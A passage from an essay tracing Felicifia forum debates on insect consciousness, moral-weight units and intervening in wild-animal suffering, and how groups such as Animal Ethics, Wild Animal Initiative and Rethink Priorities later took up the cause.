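and the expected number of conscious insects to 2.5 billion, fewer than the number of humans. The more insects there are, the less likely it becomes that they feel anything, and the two effects cancel out.

This would be a very strong reply to Tomasik if the rule were well established. But the same reasoning also counts against consciousness in mice and fish, as DanielLC accepted, and most people are far more confident that mice are conscious than that the rule is correct. In July 2013 Tomasik suggested that animals might not belong among the observers. He also imagined two planets, one where only humanlike beings are conscious and one where insects are conscious too. Both have the same number of humanlike observers, so finding oneself among them does not reveal which planet one is on. There would still be some evidence against animal consciousness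 in general, but less than the calculation for a single planet suggests.

### The problem of units

In July 2009, DanielLC pointed out a more basic problem with averaging moral weights. Tomasik's method sets the weight of a human's suffering at 1 and averages the possible weights of an insect's. One could equally set the insect's at 1 and average the possible weights of a human's, and the two methods can give opposite answers.

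Suppose there is a 50% chance that an insect counts as much as a human, and a 50% chance that a human counts ten billion times as much as an insect. The ten-billion figure is invented to make the reversal easy to see.

| Unit | Average value of the other | All 10¹⁸ insects | All 10¹⁰ humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human = 1 | One insect ≈ 0.5 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁰ |
| One insect = 1 | One human ≈ 5 × 10⁹ | 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁹ |

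Insects in total matter 50 million times as much as people when value is measured in humans, but people matter 50 times as much as insects when it is measured in insects. With a human-to-insect ratio of a million, which is closer to the difference in neurons, insects matter more in both units, by a factor of 50 million measured in humans and 200 measured in insects.

The choice of unit causes no problem if people agree on how much each pain-processing cell counts and are unsure only about facts, such as how many of these cells an insect has. It matters when they are unsure what to value, because there is then no fixed way to convert value under one moral view into value under another. Tomasik replied in 2009 that he was "stumped" by this problem.

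He returned to the problem in the summer of 2013 with an example about two elephants and a human, all about to suffer a temporary pain. An elephant has roughly a quarter as many neurons as a human. For someone evenly split between counting animals equally and weighting them by neuron count, helping the elephants is worth 1.25 times as much as helping the human when value is measured in human units, but the ratio is reversed when it is measured in elephant units.

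Tomasik at first defended using human units because he was a human and knew how much his own experience mattered. A member called utilitymonster pointed out that an insect could say the same, and recommended ignoring both calculations. Tomasik then admitted that he could still choose to care a lot about insects, but could not base this on the wager unless he also accepted wagers in the other direction, such as a tiny chance that much larger minds matter astronomically more. His lower bound of 10¹⁶ has the same weakness, because it depends on using human units.

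Shulman tried to avoid the problem by adding the two views together. Give each organism a value X and each small piece of neural tissue a value Y. For N pieces divided among Z organisms, the total is

ZX + NY

With a million pieces, and X and Y both equal to 1, a single large brain is worth 1,000,001 and a million separate organisms are worth 2,000,000. Dividing the tissue as finely as possible only doubles the value, so counting neurons gives nearly the right answer. Tomasik objected that setting X equal to Y already assumes that the number of organisms matters little. For that number to matter much, X would have to be about as large as Y multiplied by the number of pieces in an average brain. People still have to choose the ratio of X to Y, though the formula makes that choice explicit.

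### Evidence up to 2026

Experiments have made more progress on whether insects feel pain. In *Can insects feel pain?* (2022), Gibbons, Crump and colleagues assessed six orders of insects against eight criteria, including whether an animal tends its wounds and whether it weighs harm against reward. Adult flies and cockroaches met six of the criteria, bees, wasps and ants met four, and crickets met three. *Six-legged suffering*, in The Biologist, explains that a low score often reflects a shortage of good studies.

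Crickets have since shown stronger signs of pain. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Insects Feel Pain?* describes an experiment that Thomas White and colleagues at the University of Sydney published in May 2026, using 80 house crickets from a pet supply company. The researchers touched one of each cricket's antennae with a soldering iron at 65°C for five seconds. On other occasions they used a cold iron or only handled the cricket. Observers who did not know which treatment each cricket had received then watched ten minutes of film. Crickets were more than twice as likely to groom the affected antenna after the hot iron as after the cold one, and they groomed it for about four times as long as after handling alone. They were therefore attending to the heated antenna, whether or not it hurt, rather than just becoming agitated.

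Normal walking does not show that an injury has had no lasting effect on an insect. In *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia*, Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026) cut off one foot from each of 100 black garden ants and compared them with 100 that they had only anaesthetised and handled. The amputees moved about as well as the others, but four days later they sped up on a warming plate at 36°C, while the uninjured ants did so only at 38°C. Burned ants did limp, 43% of them after 20 minutes against 3% of the controls, but burns also killed more ants, so the limp may have been just mechanical damage.

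Vorjans and colleagues distinguished greater sensitivity from felt pain and called their results "far from conclusive". Sceptics can still make the argument from norns. *Do insects feel pain?*, an academic review with the same title as biznor's thread, concludes that robots show more humanlike "pain-like" behaviour than insects do. The case for insect pain is considerably stronger than in 2010, and Tomasik's figure of 0.2 no longer looks eccentric, but the evidence alone does not yield a probability.

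It helps even less with moral weight, because a cricket that grooms for four times as long is not necessarily in four times as much pain. In an earlier report, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found no good way to measure how intensely different species feel. The report gives a reason to doubt that insects have only the faintest feelings, since such faint pain would be poor at making an animal avoid harm. It also finds little evidence for Tomasik's suggestion that a few active pain neurons could feel like the worst thing in the world to a tiny brain. The most promising measure it describes is a pattern of brain waves that may track the intensity of pain, but the evidence for that comes from humans and other mammals.

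## Should people intervene in nature, and what grew out of the threads?

Felicifia's members mostly agreed that people had no good way to reduce suffering in nature on a large scale. Tomasik and a few others therefore wanted to spread concern for wild animals first. One member, Daniel Dorado, helped found an organisation that does this.

### Could anyone redesign an ecosystem?

In July 2011 Ruairi passed on a friend's doubt about Pearce's plan to abolish suffering. As Ruairi understood it, Pearce wanted to give predators contraceptives, and the friend wondered how anyone could make enough for so many animals. Tomasik was more pessimistic than Pearce. He thought that current technology could reach only large animals, but that small animals were what made the problem so big. In his view, someone who only wanted to help large animals might as well improve farms, where conditions are easier to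 control. He thought people would need AI and "lots of small robots" to help small fish and insects, other than by preventing them from existing.

Gedusa, another member, listed powerful supercomputers, molecular nanotechnology, robotics and possibly advanced AI among the missing tools. People would also need to know that replacing one species with another would reduce suffering in certain other species without changing the rest of the ecosystem much. Wildlife managers might reduce suffering inside a reserve with contraception or culling, but Gedusa did not think society would make the effort, or that utilitarians should pay for it.

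Arepo found this slightly too pessimistic, arguing that although nobody can foresee all the effects of an act, its expected value is still positive if the first effect is good and there is no reason to expect the later ones to be bad on balance. Arepo suggested starting with the predators that kill most painfully, since whatever evolved to take their place would probably kill less cruelly. But in 2010 Arepo had warned that wiping out predators leads to population booms and crashes, with famine and disease. That is a reason to expect bad later effects, so the case for removing a predator depends on knowing what would happen to its prey. Gedusa agreed that removing the worst predators would probably help, but thought the gains were too small to justify the cost.

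### Destroying habitat

A cruder way to reduce suffering in nature is to reduce habitat. In *How I Started Writing about Wild-Animal Suffering*, Tomasik recalls that he grew up as an environmentalist and at first assumed that preserving habitat was good for animals. But in October 2005 he wrote to Singer to ask whether a utilitarian would have to support destroying the rainforest if insects' lives were mostly suffering. In January 2013 he offered some tentative advice for daily life in spindoctor's thread. He suggested that wasting paper towels might be right, because deforestation might be good on balance, but that leaving the lights on was probably wrong, because global warming would probably increase the number of insects. He described the uncertainty as very high.

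DanielLC objected in 2011 that people who destroy nature can't undo it if they find out they were wrong. Arepo added that biodiversity helps science, and that the benefit could compound because better technology speeds up further progress, so a discovery lost today also delays later ones. If enough of humanity's descendants benefit, the gain could exceed all the suffering in nature in the meantime. Arepo offered this as a consideration, not a confident claim. Dorado replied that people should look for sources of discovery that involve less suffering.

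DanielLC then suggested killing many of the animals and leaving the plants, which seemed to provide most of the benefits. Hedonic Treader doubted that ecosystems work that way, and DanielLC conceded that plants would need insects to pollinate them. Keeping insects would give up much of the gain, because they make up most of the animals that worried Tomasik.

In October LadyMorgana became suspicious of where DanielLC's objection could lead. If people should keep nature because they may learn more about it, perhaps they should also take life to other planets, where it might produce more knowledge. The objection would also imply waiting even if people were 99% sure that the world contains a million times more suffering than happiness. Tomasik answered that knowledge is useful only to people who can act on it, and he doubted that human values would control the future at all. He guessed that people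 who wait have a 1% chance of being able to act on what they learn, while people who act now have a 10% chance of influencing the outcome, so later action would have to be about ten times as good to justify waiting.

The calculation leaves something out. Let X be the value of the outcome if nobody controls it, L the value of better-informed action later, and N the value of acting now. Waiting is better if

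0.99X + 0.01L > 0.90X + 0.10N

or L > 10N − 9X. Tomasik's factor of ten is right only if X is zero. If the uncontrolled outcome is as bad as acting now is good, later action has to be more than 19 times as good. Tomasik did say that he had thought about his equations for no more than five minutes.

### Would pessimists have to bomb the rainforest?

The question Tomasik had put to Singer came up on the forum in February 2014. *The Nuclear Option and The Psychology of Happiness* (Darklight, 2014) argued that if most wild lives are not worth living, it seems to follow that someone should bomb the rainforest, or at least use an imaginary bomb that kills painlessly. Darklight thought the premises were wrong, because people tend to return to their usual level of happiness after good or bad events, and animals may do the same. DanielLC replied that the usual level might be close to zero, and that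 no animal gets used to its own death.

Darklight also objected to counting small animals equally with large ones. An elephant has 23 billion neurons and an ant 250,000, so by neuron count the elephant's happiness is worth 92,000 times as much. Suppose that an elephant has 21 happy years, after the rest of its life cancels out, and that an ant killed by a spider suffers the equivalent of one bad year. Then one elephant makes up for

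21 × 92,000 = 1,932,000

ant deaths. Tomasik thought that a straight count gave far too much weight to big brains, and preferred to raise the number of neurons to the power of two-fifths. The elephant is then worth only about 97 ants, and its happiness makes up for about 2,000 deaths. DanielLC added that insects and other very small animals probably predominate even by weight.

Darklight recommended treating happiness and suffering in nature as cancelling out until somebody knows more. DanielLC replied that people need to find out whether they do, because so much depends on the answer.

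Tomasik said there were several other reasons not to bomb the rainforest but did not list them. DanielLC's point about irreversible mistakes is an obvious candidate, but Tomasik did not find it particularly strong, because he thought people would be able to replace nature with any ecosystem they liked within a few centuries. This assumes that people would still know what they had lost. Such proposals can also put off potential supporters, as Tomasik had seen on another forum in 2010. A vegan there called his article "sensible and true" but was distressed by the thought of laying cement over grassland, and decided to go on opposing human cruelty instead.

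### A campaign for concern

In March 2010, spindoctor proposed a lobby group to change what people thought, since nobody could yet do much for the animals. Three cases gave reason for hope. A BBC cameraman had been distressed by filming Komodo dragons that waited days for a wounded animal to weaken. Another had rescued a penguin from a hole in the snow, breaking the BBC's rule against interfering. After the 2009 Australian bushfires, a koala drinking from a firefighter's bottle had become famous around the world.

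Arepo pointed out that people find such animals appealing and care much less about spiders. People also like many predators, such as sharks. Human interventions in nature have often gone wrong, and people benefit from biodiversity. Those who think wild lives are good on balance might want more of them, while those who think the opposite might want to wipe out most non-human life once people could manage without it. Arepo leaned towards the second view but found that remedy "very emotionally unpalatable".

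A vegan member, Gee Joe, thought farmed animals should come first because people can help them now by not eating them, whereas talk of helping wild animals would make campaigners look mad. Critics already used Singer's strangest opinions to dismiss his views on poverty and farming. Gee Joe was willing to spread the idea of helping wild animals, but much less often than the general case against mistreating animals.

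spindoctor replied that no law of history was leading people towards concern for wild animals. Future generations might look after the animals under human control and still believe that nature should remain pristine. Arepo thought there was little danger of the idea dying out, because it followed directly from utilitarianism. spindoctor, who was new to utilitarianism, deferred to Arepo on this, but Tomasik did not. He wrote that few people were as consistent about reducing suffering as Arepo, and later posted comments from animal-rights forums to show how many of their members wanted to leave nature alone. A few comments are not a survey, but they came from people who already cared about animals. Jesper Östman had noticed something similar among utilitarians he knew: the vegans accepted the importance of wild animals less easily than those who thought eating meat might be justified.

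Tomasik's main aim was to stop later generations from creating more wild animal suffering. In December 2012 he wrote that they might take wildlife into space or run simulations containing animals that could feel. He thought that if a single AI took over the world, its values would matter most, so he wanted to reach the people who might build one, and young people in mathematics and science. If ordinary politics continued, he thought spreading concern widely would be about as good. Hedonic Treader thought that most of the suffering in an AI-built future would occur in computer processes unlike any animal. Tomasik took this seriously, but he considered wild animals the most concrete cause and the least likely to fail. He proposed starting an organisation for artificial minds in about five to seven years.

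This aim avoids some of the difficulties with ecosystems, because people don't need to understand a food web to avoid copying it. But not everyone accepts it. Tomasik had met a man who agreed that there is a great deal of suffering among wild animals and still wanted humans to spread life through the universe.

### Money for what?

Peter Hurford worried that the campaign gave people nothing to do. Online advertisements for vegetarianism ask people to change their behaviour, and those who do often change their beliefs as well. Tomasik answered that many people had supported gay rights without a personal stake or a particular action to take, and that sympathisers could pay for research.

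In January 2013 Hedonic Treader asked how much money a charity for wild animals could use well. Tomasik gave these guesses:

| Staff | Cost per year | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25,000 | Highest |
| 4 to 6 | $125,000 | Still extremely high |
| 50 | $1.5 million | High |
| 500 | $15 million | Modest |

The first employee would do basic outreach. A few more would recruit graduate students in philosophy and ecology to write on the subject, and a staff of 50 could study specific ecological questions. Tomasik thought even the largest version would compete with Vegan Outreach, which hands out leaflets about farmed animals.

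By July 2014 Hedonic Treader had come to distrust advocacy, because it depends on making people care about something they otherwise wouldn't. Hedonic Treader argued that good meat substitutes would do more for farmed animals than advertisements, just as better contraceptives would lower birth rates more than calls for chastity, and that research could likewise make it cheaper to reduce suffering in nature. Tomasik replied that research mainly helps in the short term, while a movement can respond to new situations and persuade governments to pay for far bigger projects. He would have favoured a technology that changed attitudes as effectively as meat grown from cells might, but he knew of none for wild animals.

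Hedonic Treader's examples are all products that people want for their own sake, and it is hard to think of such a product that would help a newly hatched fish. But research can itself attract supporters, and later organisations have relied on this.

### Animal Ethics

In April 2010, Tomasik invited spindoctor to work with him on a website and perhaps an organisation, saying he knew a few others who were interested. spindoctor never replied in the thread. In December 2012, Tomasik wrote that "our wild-animal organization has finally arrived" after about three years. In April 2014, Dorado linked to the Animal Ethics website, and Tomasik replied, "Yes, it finally happened."

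Tomasik did not name the organisation in 2012, but it was almost certainly Animal Ethics. He had posted a friend's email about what "we" should emphasise, and when he quoted the same sentence again he left in the initials AE. Three years before December 2012 is the end of 2009, a few months before spindoctor proposed a lobby group, so that proposal cannot have been the origin of Animal Ethics.

Tomasik traces the organisation's origin to an email from Oscar Horta, a Spanish philosopher, who wrote early in 2008 to ask for contact details so that he could cite Tomasik's essay on vegetarianism. Tomasik mentioned his essay on wild animals, and Horta agreed that the subject was important and discussed it with friends in Spain and Latin America. When the two men later wanted to start the organisation, Tomasik had no time, so Horta began work on it with some friends. The first emails came several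 months before the 2008 forum opened.

Animal Ethics gives a different but compatible account of its beginnings. According to Animal Charity Evaluators' *Conversation with Leah McKelvie and Oscar Horta, Animal Ethics*, an interview from August 2015, the organisation began in 2012 with McKelvie, Horta and Dorado as directors. They wanted to fill three gaps in animal advocacy: work on wild animals, work against speciesism (discrimination by species), and efforts to make philosophers' arguments better known. The interview doesn't mention Felicifia or Tomasik, although Tomasik served on Animal Charity Evaluators' board between 2012 and 2015. Animal Ethics' *About us*, which still lists Dorado and McKelvie as board members, doesn't mention Felicifia or Tomasik either.

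Dorado is the clearest link between the forum and Animal Ethics. He joined Felicifia in December 2009, and in the 2011 thread he preferred to talk about reducing wild animal suffering because "abolition" sounded all-or-nothing to him. But he may have come to the subject through Horta's circle, and nothing he posted in these threads shows that the forum led him to it.

Animal Ethics has remained small. In 2015 it had one full-time employee and many volunteers. Its revenue in 2025 was about $170,000, not far above Tomasik's second level. It now supports vaccinating animals and helping them in natural disasters, and studies how future technology might help wild animals on a large scale.

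### Wild Animal Initiative and a database

Most of the money now goes to research. Wild Animal Initiative, which dates from January 2019 according to its *Quick facts*, formed from the merger of two small groups, Utility Farm and Wild-Animal Suffering Research. One of its early researchers had worked part-time for Animal Ethics on outreach to academics. Its budget was about $3.8 million in 2025, and its target for 2026 is $4.1 million. Both figures lie between Tomasik's third and fourth levels, but Animal Charity Evaluators' 2025 review, *Wild Animal Initiative*, lists only 20 staff, because much of the money goes to outside scientists. Since 2023 the organisation has given $4.7 million to 72 projects, an average of about $65,000 each.

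The aim is to build an academic field that other funders will eventually support. This combines Hedonic Treader's wish for research with Tomasik's wish for a movement that outgrows its first donors. The same review found the strategy convincing but could not estimate how much suffering a dollar prevents. It noted that animals will benefit only if wildlife managers and policymakers act on the results. Wild Animal Initiative plans to offer its first grants for field trials of interventions in 2027. Critics on the EA Forum have complained that, after seven years, it still cannot point to any animals it has helped.

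Rethink Priorities has looked for things that people could do sooner. For *A Database of Near-Term Interventions for Wild Animals*, from March 2026, researchers spent about 20 hours on each short report and scored the options for scale, risk to other species and value to the movement. One option is a contraceptive bait for city pigeons. Another is to release a moth's sex pheromone in rice fields so that males cannot find females, a method associated with 40–56% fewer pesticide applications in Indonesia.

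The researchers found no intervention that would appeal to people of every outlook, and they had Gedusa's difficulty even with a task as simple as clearing a blocked culvert. Clearing it lets fish move along a stream, but many of the fish eat other fish and their eggs, and the population on each side may have settled at its own level. The researcher who studied culverts could not tell whether the fish would be better off on average. The scores also leave out the risk of shortening or preventing good lives, so readers who think wild animals are mostly happy have to account for that risk themselves.

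Several options resemble proposals from the forum. Pigeon contraception is similar to the plan that Ruairi's friend doubted. Elsewhere, Rethink Priorities mentions developing an insecticide that kills faster or hurts less, as Tomasik suggested in 2008. The database's contributors include the team of Screwworm Free Future, which wants to eradicate a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living animals. This goal is close to Arepo's idea of starting with the cruellest predators. But there is no evidence that any of these options came from Felicifia. Vets and farmers have their own reasons to fight screwworm, and pigeon contraceptives are already sold as pest control.

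### How much came from the forum?

Hurford, who ran Felicifia in its last years, later co-founded Rethink Priorities. In 2012 he worried that people who care about wild animals have nothing to do, and the database also addresses that worry. This is evidence that the forum brought together people who went on to do such work, but not that their plans came from the threads.

Tomasik's essays probably mattered more than the threads. They had persuaded spindoctor before the lobby group was proposed on the forum, and Tomasik could mention them to Horta. Facebook also mattered. Tomasik started a group there in 2010, and after a friend revived it in 2012, it led him to meet Adriano Mannino and Lukas Gloor, who became close collaborators. The group had 1,370 members by August 2015. In 2010, spindoctor had guessed that there were 100 or fewer committed people, though joining a group takes much less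 commitment.

Ideas about wild animal suffering also spread through academic work. Tomasik found Ng's paper through a footnote in an article on diet and animal welfare, and Horta has said that one reason for founding Animal Ethics was to promote welfare biology, the science Ng had proposed. Horta also published on suffering and population dynamics in a philosophy journal in 2010. Wild Animal Initiative's programme of measuring how wild animals fare is closer to Ng's proposal than to anything in spindoctor's thread.

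Later research has focused much less on Tomasik's main aim. Rethink Priorities favoured interventions whose technology could plausibly be ready within ten years, and few people expect anyone to seed other planets with wildlife by then.
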